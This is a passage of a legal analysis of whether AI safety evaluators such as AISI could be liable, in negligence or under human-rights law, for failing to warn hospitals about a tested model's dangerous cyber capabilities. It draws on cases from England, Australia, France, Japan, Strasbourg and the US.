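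Some academics want the courts to go further. Qian (2025), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, argues for a duty of care on governments that use algorithms to detect welfare fraud, partly because clear legal limits would help officials as well as claimants. Qian draws on *Dorset Yacht* and on *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972), a building-inspection case that the House of Lords later overruled. Qian's argument concerns harm caused by a government's own system, so it would support a claim over an AI test that went wrong much better than a claim over a failure to warn.

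The hospitals might have no claim even under the reforms proposed by Lady Hale and by Tofaris and Steel. Both proposals would protect people who face a particular and serious risk, but the institute knew only that its findings affected every organisation with a certain kind of software. The patients' families would have a better argument if the institute had learned that criminals were about to attack those five hospitals.

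The English courts are unlikely to change this rule soon. The UK Supreme Court said it would not have been realistic to ask it to depart from *Michael*, which lower courts must follow. Australian and Canadian judges have been more willing to find that a public body owed a duty. English claimants can bring separate claims under human-rights law, and Parliament could write a duty to warn, with a right to damages, into the AI bill that MPs have asked for.

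## Public bodies that knew of a danger and did not act

In English law, a public body that knows of a danger has no duty to act on it unless an exception applies. Some foreign courts give knowledge more weight. Public bodies in Australia, France and Japan have had to pay damages for doing too little about an inspection result or scientific warning they held, though other claimants with similar complaints have lost. None of these cases involved software, but they suggest what a court would ask about an AI evaluator that held an alarming test result.

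### The council and the fireplace

The most useful case for the hospitals comes from Beaufort, a small town in Victoria, Australia. In August 1988 a council building inspector examined a fireplace in a fish and chip shop where the tenants also lived. The brickwork had partly collapsed, so flames could get into the wall, and he thought a fire might spread along the whole row of shops. He told the tenant not to use the fireplace until it was safe, and repeated this in a letter.

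The tenant ignored him, and the council never checked. In January 1990 the tenant passed the lease to the Stamatopoulos family without mentioning the defect. They lit a fire one night that May, and it destroyed the building and damaged the shop next door.

In *Pyrenees Shire Council v Day* (1998), the High Court of Australia held the council liable to the neighbours and, by a majority, to the new tenants. The council could have ordered repairs, prosecuted anyone who disobeyed, or done the work itself. The claim would probably have failed in England, because the council in *Stovin* also knew about a danger and had the power to remove it, yet was not held liable.

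The Australian judges gave different reasons. Justice Gummow relied on the council's control over the danger together with its knowledge of it. Hardly anyone else knew about the defect, and the council's engineer had learned from a solicitor's enquiry that a new tenant was moving in. Gummow thought the council should at least have followed up the repairs and told the newcomers about the defect. He saw no evidence that doing so would have disrupted the council's budget or priorities.

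Chief Justice Brennan started from the statute. He thought that if Parliament gives a body a power in order to protect a particular class of people, and the body has no good reason for not using it, members of that class could claim damages. Nobody could claim if the power exists for the benefit of the public generally, and he doubted that anyone could if the body merely supervises someone else who has to protect the claimant. A regulator of frontier AI would mostly supervise developers, for the benefit of everyone, so either limit could defeat a claim by the hospitals.

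Justice Toohey relied on a doctrine called general reliance, under which a community may depend on an authority for protection that people cannot arrange for themselves. He would have compensated the neighbours but not the tenants, who were responsible for the building they occupied. Brennan and Gummow rejected the doctrine. Even if a court revived it, the hospitals would resemble the neighbours in that they could not have known of the danger, but they would also resemble the tenants because they were responsible for their own software.

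The silent institute behaved much as the council did, but an evaluator such as AISI cannot order anyone to repair anything.

Since 1998, Australian states have made it harder to win claims against public bodies that knew of a danger and did not act. In New South Wales, for example, a claim over how an authority used, or failed to use, its special statutory powers generally succeeds only if no authority could have considered the conduct reasonable.

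### When officials know enough

Officials often learn of a danger gradually, so a court may have to decide when they knew enough to act. In its ruling of 9 April 1993 on contaminated blood, the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, set that date at 22 November 1984. The claimant, M. D., had caught HIV from blood products used to treat haemophilia. Scientists had accepted since November 1983 that transfusions could transmit the virus, and since October 1984 that heating blood products inactivated it. On 22 November 1984 Dr Brunet, an epidemiologist in the health ministry, reported both facts to the government's advisory commission on transfusion.

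The court did not blame the state for anything before that date, because the earlier information was contradictory and uncertain. From then on, the health minister should have banned unheated products. He had the power to do so, and heated products were available on the international market. The ministry issued only a circular, and nobody could show that it had gone out before 20 October 1985. The state therefore had to compensate everyone who caught HIV from transfusions of unheated products between the two dates. The court awarded two million francs to M. D., who had received products from five batches in that period.

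The ministry was at fault for not acting once it knew of a serious risk and a way to avoid it, even if it did not know whether every batch was contaminated. A lower court had required proof of serious fault, but the Conseil d'Etat held that ordinary fault was enough, given the state's extensive powers over the blood service and the purpose of those powers. The state worked so closely with the transfusion centres that it could not reduce the damages by blaming them, though it could seek a contribution from them afterwards.

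Japan's Supreme Court also fixed a date when it ruled in October 2004 on mercury poisoning around Minamata Bay. The chemical company Chisso had discharged methylmercury into the sea, and people who ate the local fish suffered severe neurological damage. A company doctor reported the first patients in May 1956. According to the Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law's case note, *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*, officials knew of 71 patients and 28 deaths by 1959. When the health ministry said in 1958 that the poison probably came from a factory in the town, the trade ministry wanted it to make no definite statement until someone had identified the substance. The trade ministry later asked Chisso to treat its wastewater but did not use its legal powers.

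The court found that by the end of November 1959 the state could have recognised that an organic mercury compound from Chisso's factory was very probably the cause. It could also have measured the mercury in the wastewater. By the end of December it could have set limits and ordered Chisso to clean up or to stop using the plant responsible. Under Japanese law, a failure to use a regulatory power is unlawful if it is extremely unreasonable given the power's purpose and the circumstances. The state and the prefecture were therefore liable from January 1960.

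Japan's top court awarded 37 victims of Minamata mercury poisoning a total of ¥71.5 million, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *State to blame for Minamata disease* (2004). Eight others got nothing because they had moved away before 1960, as ENN's *Japan's Top Court Orders Government to Pay Minamata Mercury Poisoning Victims* reported. The ruling came 22 years after the victims sued in 1982.

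It would usually be easier to establish when an AI evaluator learned of a danger, because its staff write reports on their tests. The French and Japanese rulings suggest that the evaluator could not wait for proof that criminals had used the model. However, a court would probably allow time to repeat a test if the first results were inconsistent, as early results from AI evaluations often are. The comparison is also limited because both governments had the power to order an end to the harm, and both countries have general rules on state liability that do not depend on the English distinction between acts and omissions.

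### A warning that stayed inside the government's own programme

An English court has also held the government liable for mishandling a scientific warning. Between 1959 and 1985, nearly 2,000 British children with a growth-hormone deficiency received hormone taken from the pituitary glands of dead people. Some of it transmitted Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. The Medical Research Council, a public body that funds medical research, started the programme, and the Department of Health later took it over. According to The Independent, Dr Alan Dickinson told the council about the risk in 1977.

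In July 1996 Mr Justice Morland found the Medical Research Council and the Department of Health negligent for failing to pass on scientists' concerns about growth hormone treatment. Had they passed these on, the treatment would probably have been suspended from July 1977, according to the BMJ's *Growth hormone deaths blamed on MRC and DoH* (1996). The claimants complained that officials never held an informed and frank reappraisal of the programme, and said they should have done so in both 1973–74 and 1977, according to a summary in the Medical Law Reports' *N v United Kingdom Research Council; The CJD Litigation* (1996). The judge did not find the earlier conduct negligent.

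At first, only the families of patients who had started treatment after 1 July 1977 could recover compensation. The Court of Appeal removed that restriction in November 1997 (Dyer, 1997, *British families win compensation over CJD deaths*). By May 1998, 20 cases qualified, according to the BMJ's *Families win right to compensation over CJD* (1998).

The families did not have to overcome the omissions rule as the hospitals would, because the government's own programme had supplied the hormone that killed the patients. An evaluator tests a model that somebody else supplies, so the ruling would be a much better precedent against a health department that supplied an AI system to hospitals after its own scientists had raised concerns about it.

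### When a delay is a policy choice

Six years later, the same judge rejected a claim over a late warning about aspirin, which can contribute to Reye's syndrome, a rare but very serious condition in children. In October 1982 the mother of an American girl who had died after taking aspirin wrote to Britain's health department. The department replied that the evidence did not establish a causal link and that no warning was necessary. The Committee on Safety of Medicines, the government's expert advisers, received the preliminary results of a British study in February 1986 and discussed them in March, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament.

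On 21 May 1986 a mother gave junior aspirin to her five-year-old daughter, who had chickenpox. The girl developed Reye's syndrome, which left her severely disabled and unable to speak, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Liability of advisory body to an individual*. In June a minister told Parliament that there was now enough evidence that aspirin might contribute to the condition.

In *Smith v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the judge held that the government had owed the girl no duty of care over the timing of the warning. The timing was a discretionary policy decision, even though officials had fallen behind their own timetable. He also thought it reasonable to delay a public warning until the people who would have to act on it were ready, and did not consider a delay of about a month negligent. The minister was the licensing authority for medicines and could have suspended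 aspirin's licence, according to the Medical Law Reports summary of the case, but that power did not create a duty to warn quickly.

*Smith* would help the silent institute if its staff had considered the hospitals and decided to wait, for example to give the developer 30 days to finish the repair. It would help much less if nobody had thought about the hospitals, or if the 30 days had passed and nobody had returned to the file. In *Pyrenees*, the council could not point to any policy reason for its inaction after the inspector's letter.

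Canada's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Nelson (City) v Marchi* (2021). The city had cleared snow from parking spaces into a continuous bank along the pavement, and a woman injured her leg crossing it. The city argued that its snow clearing was a matter of policy. The court disagreed because there was no evidence that anyone had weighed competing public goals when deciding to leave the snow there. It ordered a new trial on whether the city had been careless.

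Under this approach, a body that deliberately keeps quiet can, oddly, be safer in court than one that forgets to send a warning. The approach still makes sense because judges are poorly placed to decide whether warning hospitals in May would have done more harm than warning them in June, but they can easily see when nobody considered the question. An evaluator that wants this protection should record who decided to delay a warning, why, and when they would review the decision.

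### Large groups and indirect control

In Australia, the High Court refused to extend *Pyrenees* to a regulator with only general knowledge of a risk. In early 1997, hundreds of people caught hepatitis A from oysters grown in Wallis Lake, New South Wales, after heavy rain washed human sewage into the water. The state government could have closed the fishery, and the local council had powers over some sources of pollution. Both knew the lake was exposed to pollution, but not that this crop carried the virus.

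In *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2002), the court held that neither the council nor the state owed the consumers a duty of care. The council had no control over the growing or sale of oysters. The state had left much of the safety work to an industry-run programme, and Chief Justice Gleeson regarded the extent of state regulation as a political question rather than one for a court. A government that relies on voluntary AI testing could make the same argument, but it would be weaker if the government's own evaluator had identified a specific flaw in a specific model.

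Canadian courts have rejected claims alleging much more specific knowledge. In *Cooper v Hobart* (2001), an investor sued the official who licensed mortgage brokers in British Columbia. She alleged that he knew by August 1996 of serious breaches by the broker Eron but did not suspend its licence until October 1997. More than 3,000 investors had lent money through Eron and said it owed them C$182 million.

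The Supreme Court of Canada stopped the claim before trial. In Canada, a claimant must show foreseeable harm and a sufficiently close relationship with the defendant, and even then a court may refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons. The judges found that the official owed his duties to the public as a whole rather than to individual investors. They also worried that a duty to investors would make taxpayers insure private investments and expose the government to claims from a group whose size it could not control.

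The claim in *Attis v Canada* (2008) also failed, even though it involved physical injury. Women with silicone breast implants alleged that the federal health department had failed to keep unsafe implants off the market and to warn patients. Ontario's Court of Appeal held that the department owed them no duty because it regulated the devices for the public generally and had no direct dealings with the women, and because the manufacturers were primarily responsible for safety. The hospitals would have trouble distinguishing this case, because they too would be suing a regulator over somebody else's product.

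The same court had taken a more generous view the year before, in *Sauer v Canada*. Cattle farmers blamed the government for allowing animal feed that could spread mad cow disease. The court let their claim proceed, partly because Canada had publicly presented its feed rules as a protection for farmers. The farmers lost at trial in 2022. Public statements may therefore help a claim get past the first stage in Canada. This would help the hospitals in the variant where the institute reassured them, though they could still lose at trial.

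### Whether acting would have prevented the harm

A claimant who proves that a regulator knew of a danger and had the power to act can still lose on causation. In July 2002 a Japanese government committee estimated a 20 per cent chance of a major tsunami-generating earthquake along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast, within 30 years. In 2008 an affiliate of TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, used this assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO commissioned more research instead of building defences immediately. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

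About 3,700 evacuees sued, arguing that the industry minister should have forced TEPCO to protect the plant. A high court in Sendai agreed with some of them and found that the minister could have foreseen the danger by the end of 2002. The Supreme Court of Japan reversed that decision on 17 June 2022 by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that an order to TEPCO would probably have led to a sea wall designed for the wave in the 2008 estimate. The real earthquake was far larger, the water near the main buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep instead of the estimated 2.6, and the sea also came in from the east, where the estimate had shown no flooding. The majority therefore could not find that an order would have prevented the accident.

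The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought that the state should also have required watertight buildings, which could have saved the plant even if water got past a wall. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a campaign group, complained in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* that the judges had avoided ruling clearly on whether the tsunami was foreseeable. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the Tokyo High Court later held, in a separate case against TEPCO's former executives, that the tsunami was not foreseeable.

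AI evaluators could often argue, as in the Fukushima case, that acting on a warning would not have prevented the harm. Suppose the institute's tests showed that the model could exploit a flaw in hospital login systems, and criminals later used the model to attack the backup software. A warning might have led the hospitals to fix only the login flaw, which would not have stopped the attack. The hospitals would reply, as Miura did, that a sensible response would have been broader, such as disconnecting old machines and keeping copies of patient records offline. The causal link was simpler in the Minamata case, because an order to stop the discharge would have kept more mercury out of the bay.

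### The cladding test before Grenfell

In 2001 the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, tested cladding systems for the British department responsible for building regulations. One system used aluminium panels with a core of plain polyethylene, a flammable plastic, and it burned violently. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten its rules. In June 2017 a fire spread up panels of this type on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The government's failure to act on the test never led to a judgment on liability.

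The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, criticised the department for this and found that the department was well aware of the risks of such panels by 2016. An inquiry cannot decide civil liability. About 900 survivors, bereaved relatives and local residents had settled their claims in 2023, reportedly for around £150 million, with a group of companies and public bodies that included the department. The settlement did not establish whether the department had owed them a duty of care.

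The department would have had strong defences. In 2001 it knew that a type of panel was dangerous, but the refurbishment that put the panels on Grenfell Tower was more than a decade away. Its silence was an omission, and courts usually treat the writing of national rules as a policy matter. The claimants' best answer would have been to point to the department's official guidance, which builders and manufacturers had used to justify combustible cladding. If the guidance misled people about what was safe, the department had arguably made matters worse. The claim would then resemble the one in the hospital example against the institute that reassured the public.

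Sixteen years passed between the test and the Grenfell fire, and the public learned the details of the test only because of the investigations that followed. If an AI evaluator found a danger and did not publish the result, the harm could come much sooner, but victims might find the result just as hard to discover.

### How the AI bodies compare

Specific knowledge and direct control best explain why some claims succeeded. The council in Beaufort knew that a particular fireplace needed repair and could order the work, while the authorities at Wallis Lake knew only that the water might be polluted. Knowledge alone was not enough, since the Canadian investors lost despite alleging that the public body knew a great deal.

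The size of the group at risk is a less reliable guide. It mattered a great deal in *Cooper*, but the French and Japanese courts compensated people from large groups. The successful claimants also had stronger cases because they had suffered physical injury or property damage, whereas the investors in *Cooper* had lost only money.

In the table below, "strong" means that a factor supports a duty to act on information about dangerous capabilities. The comparison with CAISSI is only a rough guide, because American federal law has its own rules on suing the government.

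| Factor | AISI | CAISSI | A future licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific knowledge of the danger | Strong for models it has tested; weak for models it cannot get | Strong for models it has tested under voluntary agreements | Strong, if it can demand tests and incident reports |
| A small, identifiable group at risk | Weak, unless the tests point to particular organisations | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, unless its rules protect a defined group such as hospitals |
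| Control over the danger | Weak: it can persuade, advise and publish | Weak, although other parts of the government can restrict exports | Strong: it can delay or stop a release |
| No policy reason for the delay | Mixed: strong if staff forgot to act, weak if they delayed a warning to allow a repair | Mixed, with national security as a further possible reason for secrecy | Mixed: weak for a decision to approve, strong for a failure to enforce its own conditions |

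AISI would therefore be hard to sue even under the Australian approach. The hospitals' case would be strongest if AISI found that only five hospitals used the vulnerable software, because the group at risk would be small and AISI could warn them with a few telephone calls. Even then, the Court of Appeal's decision in *Woodcock* would be an obstacle in England.

A licensing body would be more exposed to liability, particularly after approving a model. If it allowed the release on condition that the developer finish the repair within 30 days, and then never checked, the facts would be close to what happened in Beaufort. The regulator could not easily describe its failure to check as a policy. Its lawyers would probably rely on Brennan's doubt about bodies that merely supervise others, and on *Attis*. Parliament could settle the argument in advance by stating in the licensing statute whom the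 regulator must protect and whether those people can claim damages if it fails to enforce its conditions.

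## Human-rights duties to protect life and to inform

English negligence law treats AISI and a private security researcher alike if both keep quiet about a dangerous model, but human-rights law treats them differently. The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty between 46 states, and only those states can breach it. Article 2 requires them to protect everyone's right to life by law. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must therefore take active steps against some dangers that other people create. Lawyers call this kind of duty a positive obligation.

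Liberty's *Article 2 / Right to Life* explains that the Human Rights Act 1998 put Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights into UK law. The Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach a Convention right, including by failing to act. AISI has this duty because it is part of a government department, but the researcher does not, however much she knows.

### Threats to particular people

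In 1987 a London schoolteacher called Paget-Lewis became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. According to the family, he stalked the boy, took his surname and told people on three occasions that he intended to commit a murder. The police knew about much of this. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, decided in 1998, set the test that courts still use. Authorities breach Article 2 if they knew, or ought to have known, that a criminal posed a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The judges rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count. The Osman family still lost, by 17 votes to three, according to a summary of the case. The judges found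 no decisive moment when the police knew, or should have known, that the family's lives were in real and immediate danger.

English judges have disagreed about how large the risk must be. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, who described the threshold as "a very high degree of risk" in a case about the Bloody Sunday inquiry. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), however, the UK Supreme Court held that the risk was high enough in the case of a psychiatric patient who killed herself after a hospital let her go home. An expert had put her risk of suicide at about 5 per cent when she left, rising to 20 per cent two days later.

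The words "ought to have known" matter for an evaluator that has seen an alarming but unclear result. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the European Court of Human Rights has consistently tied positive obligations to what the authorities knew or ought to have known. Assessing the risk is itself part of the duty, according to the Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). AISI would therefore risk breaching the duty if it set aside an alarming result because nobody had confirmed it.

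### Dangerous activities

The Strasbourg court does not always require that the authorities could have identified the people at risk. Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. A 1991 report found that the tip broke the regulations and exposed residents to several hazards, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*. Two years later, methane in the tip exploded, and the resulting landslide of refuse killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's family.

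In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached Article 2, which protects the right to life, after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed people living nearby. Turkey pointed out that the applicant had built his house near the tip without permission. The court replied that the authorities had not given residents the information they needed to assess the danger, and that a warning alone would not have been enough without practical measures to reduce it.

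Governments must therefore regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of activities that are dangerous by nature. The European Court of Human Rights also places particular weight on the public's right to information. The Court applied similar principles to a natural hazard in *Budayeva v Russia* (2008). Scientists had warned officials that a damaged dam left the town of Tyrnauz exposed to mudslides, and had asked for observation posts to raise the alarm. The officials neither repaired the dam nor set up the posts, and in July 2000 mudslides killed several people.

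### The duty to supply information

People can also have a right to information before anyone dies, mainly under Article 8, which protects private and family life. In *Guerra v Italy* (1998), residents of Manfredonia lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory where an earlier accident had put some 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. When the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994, they still had not received the information they needed to judge the risk of staying. The court held that Italy had breached Article 8.

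*Vilnes v Norway* (2013) is closer to an AI evaluator's position, because private companies held the information. Deep-sea divers in the North Sea suffered lasting injuries from their work. The diving companies used different decompression tables, which set how fast a diver could return to normal pressure, and treated them as business secrets. Faster tables saved money but could carry more risk. The court found that Norway should have made sure that divers received the information they needed to assess that risk. On this reasoning, a government might still have to warn people even if a developer wanted to keep its test results confidential.

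An older case limits the duty to inform. In *LCB v United Kingdom* (1998), a woman who had developed leukaemia as a child complained that nobody had warned her parents about her father's possible exposure to radiation during nuclear tests. The court said the government would have had to warn them only if it had seemed likely at the time that his exposure created a real risk to her health. She lost because the court found that this had not seemed likely.

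### Italy's Land of Fires

Criminal groups, businesses and individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste for decades in an area near Naples called the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. About 2.9 million people live there. In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988 and that cancer deaths were rising. In 2011 the US Navy told its own personnel in the area to take precautions. Italy did not adopt its first general measure to map the pollution until December 2013.

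In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 2. According to FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), this was the court's first such finding in a case about environmental pollution.

The judges did not require the applicants to prove that the waste had caused a particular illness, although Italy's main defence was that none of them had done so. It was enough that the applicants had lived for a long time in places that the state had listed as affected, and that the risk to life was serious, genuine and ascertainable. The judges also accepted that a danger lasting for decades could be "imminent", because it was continuous and the residents could not avoid it.

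Scientific uncertainty did not excuse the state either. The authorities had a duty to investigate the risk, and the European Court of Human Rights thought a government should not be able to escape that duty by failing to investigate. Some studies were publicly available, but the court held that a problem this large called for a comprehensive and accessible effort to tell people about the risks. It gave Italy two years to introduce measures including a national strategy, independent monitoring and a public information platform.

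The ruling has limits that matter for AI. According to the court's legal summary of *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), it refused to hear campaigning associations or individuals living outside the listed municipalities. The court also has not relaxed its approach to risk in every kind of case. Writing for Strasbourg Observers, Gunay Ismayilova criticised *Hasani v Sweden*, a right-to-life judgment from five weeks later, for taking "a narrow view of risk".

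### Suing AISI under the Human Rights Act

Suppose AISI is the silent institute in the hospital example, and that it knew the developer's fix was only partial.

The hospitals would probably have no claim. Only a victim can sue under the Act, and a governmental body such as an NHS trust cannot be a victim. A private hospital can, but it has no right to life, so it would have to rely on the Convention's separate protection of property, which gives governments more latitude. In *Budayeva*, the residents won their right-to-life claim but lost their claim over their damaged homes. The hospitals would therefore almost certainly not recover the £40 million.

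The relatives of patients who died could sue, as the parents did in *Rabone*. Patients who survived could also sue if the attack put their lives at real risk. Both groups would normally have one year from the breach to sue. A judge can allow longer where that is fair, which would matter to families who learned of the test results only years later.

They would next have to show what AISI knew. Its own reports would prove that it knew about the model, the vulnerable software and the remaining flaw. The hardest part of the claim would be showing that this amounted to knowledge of a real and immediate risk to life, because AISI did not know who would attack, when, or which hospitals they would choose.

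The families would not need to show that AISI knew the patients' names. In *Sarjantson v Chief Constable of Humberside Police* (2013), the Court of Appeal allowed a man to sue over a slow response to a violent attack, although the police did not know who he was when the emergency call came in. But that attack was already under way. If AISI's staff thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a lethal attack on some British hospital within six months, that risk would fall within the range in *Rabone*. But any particular patient's chance of dying would be far smaller, and *Rabone* concerned one patient whom the hospital was treating.

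The families would have a stronger argument that AISI could have done more. Its lack of power to block the release would not matter, because it could have called the health service or the National Cyber Security Centre. In *Woodcock*, the ease of making a call did not create a duty in negligence. But under *Osman*, once the risk is serious enough, failing to take an obvious and easy precaution counts strongly against an authority.

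AISI would reply that the duty is one of means rather than result, and that judges must not use hindsight. The European Court of Human Rights accepts both points. It also lets governments choose among reasonable precautions and says that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. These principles would allow AISI to wait while the developer worked on a repair. Once the release was going ahead with the flaw unrepaired, AISI would need a good reason not to warn at least the health service's security staff in confidence.

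The test for causation is easier to meet than in negligence. In *E and Others v United Kingdom* (2002), the Strasbourg court asked whether the missing measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. A family that could show a 40 per cent chance that a warning would have saved a patient would normally fail in negligence but could succeed in a human-rights claim. The Court of Appeal went further in *Sarjantson*, holding that the police could breach the duty even if a proper response would have made no difference, though that would affect the damages.

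The damages would be modest. A court awards them only where they are necessary to give the victim "just satisfaction", and English judges follow the amounts that the Strasbourg court awards. The parents in *Rabone* received £5,000 each. If ten patients died and two relatives of each were each awarded £5,000, the total would be £100,000, which could easily be less than the cost of the trial.

Many families would sue for reasons other than money. A court can declare that the government broke the law, and Article 2 also requires an effective official investigation when the state may be responsible for a death. One reason, given in *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, is that often only public authorities know enough to establish what happened. An inquest that obtained AISI's test results might matter more to the families than compensation.

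A judge would probably let the claim go to trial. In *Michael*, the Supreme Court dismissed the negligence claim of the murdered woman's family but allowed their Article 2 claim to continue. At trial, the families would be more likely to lose, because AISI knew of no particular planned attack. Their chances would improve sharply if intelligence agencies had told AISI that a criminal group was preparing to use the model against hospitals.

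### A general-purpose tool

The families could avoid the *Osman* test if a court treated releasing a frontier model as a dangerous activity, like running a rubbish tip. They would point out that the duty to protect life from dangerous activities covers private as well as public ones, and that in Italy it covered dangers created by criminals.

The comparison is limited because dumping toxic waste is harmful in itself, while most people who use a frontier model do nothing dangerous with it. The Land of Fires also had a boundary, which allowed the court to decide who was at risk. A model on the internet could help criminals attack a hospital anywhere. If everyone who might one day need a hospital counted as at risk, the duty would cover the whole population.

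Guns are a closer comparison, because they too are dangerous mainly in the wrong hands. In *Kotilainen v Finland* (2020), police had interviewed a student about disturbing online posts and let him keep his licensed pistol. The next day he killed ten people at his college. His posts contained no specific threat, so the Strasbourg court found no breach of the duty to protect identified people. It still held Finland responsible, because guns are so dangerous that the police should have taken his away as a precaution.

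That reasoning would help someone suing a licensing body that had seen warning signs and left a model on the market. It would help less against AISI, which cannot take a model away from anyone. The reasoning also depends on the high inherent risk of firearms. A court might accept that a model built for cyberattacks carries a similar risk, but would hesitate to say the same of a general-purpose assistant that hospitals use.

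The families might argue instead that Britain breached Article 2 by having no law that requires safety testing. They could not win on that argument in an English court, because the Human Rights Act does not make it unlawful to fail to introduce legislation. They would have to take the complaint to Strasbourg, where the UK would answer that it had chosen voluntary testing and that governments have wide latitude in difficult technical fields. That answer is respectable, but it is less convincing now that a committee of MPs has told the government that it cannot stop a dangerous release under these arrangements.

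### Victims in other countries

If AISI tests a model in London and criminals then use it against a hospital in Kenya, the patients there would probably have no claim, because a state owes Convention duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. In *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal* (2024), six young Portuguese people sued about thirty other governments over climate change. The Strasbourg court refused to hold that a government had jurisdiction over people abroad merely because emissions from its territory affected them.

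They could cite *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), in which two men living abroad were able to complain about surveillance because British agencies had intercepted and searched communications in Britain. But those agencies had themselves interfered with the men's privacy, whereas AISI, by staying silent, would only leave patients exposed to a danger that somebody else created.

Under a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN Human Rights Committee takes the broader view that states should control activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life abroad. Its interpretation does not bind English courts, and the UK has not agreed to let individuals bring complaints to the committee.

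### Secrecy

Governments can keep some information about dangerous capabilities secret, particularly if publishing it would show criminals how to mount an attack. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Strasbourg judges accepted that secrecy can serve a strong public interest, but they were troubled by how long it had lasted and how much it covered. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups told the Italian parliament about the buried waste, and the state kept all of his evidence secret until 2013.

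An evaluator could usually warn people without disclosing sensitive details. For example, it could tell hospitals which software to disconnect without revealing the prompts that made the model attack it. A government that classified the whole report and never reconsidered would be in a much weaker legal position than one that withheld the technical details for 60 days. British secrecy laws might still prevent an official from giving the warning without permission, but the state could not use its own laws as a defence at the European Court of Human Rights.

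### The United States

The American Constitution contains no comparable general duty. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received repeated reports of abuse and recorded their suspicions, but left him at home. His mother argued that the county had deprived him of liberty without due process of law, in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment.

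In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. The majority held that the due process clause restrains what a state does to people and does not guarantee them protection from each other. A state must look after people it has locked up, because they can no longer look after themselves, but knowing that somebody is in danger does not create a constitutional duty. A similar clause in the Fifth Amendment applies to the federal government, so the families of patients would have no constitutional claim against a federal evaluator for keeping quiet.

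The majority also noted that Wisconsin had neither created the danger to Joshua nor made him more vulnerable to it. Many lower courts have used that remark to make an exception for cases where officials create or increase a danger. One precedent suggests that the exception would not help in the variant where the institute reassured the hospitals. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Christine Todd Whitman, told New Yorkers that the air near the World Trade Center was safe to breathe. Residents sued, alleging that she knew it was not. In *Benzman v Whitman* (2008), a federal appeals court held that they had no constitutional claim against her. Families harmed by a federal evaluator's silence or reassurance would have to rely on the statutes that allow ordinary injury claims against the government.

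## Suing the United States government over a test or a silence

The Federal Tort Claims Act is the main statute for suing the federal government. It covers death, injury or loss of property that a federal employee carelessly caused at work. In 1988 Congress made the government the only defendant in such cases, so claimants cannot sue the employee for negligence. They must first file a written claim with the agency, normally within two years, and can go to court if it refuses or takes longer than six months to decide. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

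If the institute in the hospital example were CAISI and all five hospitals were American, the hospitals and the patients' families would have to show that a private person would be liable for the same conduct under state law. Their claims would also have to fall outside the Act's exceptions, which bar many suits over careless government work.

### What a private tester would owe

In *United States v Olson* (2005), injured miners in Arizona blamed careless federal mine inspectors. The US Supreme Court held that judges must compare such inspectors with private people who carry out safety inspections, not with state or city officials. English courts make a similar comparison after *Tindall*. US courts apply the law of the state where the careless act or omission took place. The NSA and CAISSI's parent agency both have their headquarters in Maryland, so a judge would probably start with Maryland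 law, including its rules on when to apply another state's law.

American states generally have an omissions rule too, but someone who takes on a safety task may have to perform it carefully. In *Indian Towing v United States* (1955), a Coast Guard lighthouse off Louisiana went dark, a tug ran aground, and seawater ruined the cargo on its barge. The government argued that only governments run lighthouses, so there was no private person to compare it with. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had done so and sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn them that it had failed.

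The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, set out a fuller version of the rule in section 324A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many state courts follow. It applies to someone who provides a service to another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If the provider is careless and the third person suffers physical harm, the provider is liable in any of these situations:

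- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third person.
- The other person or the third person relied on the service.

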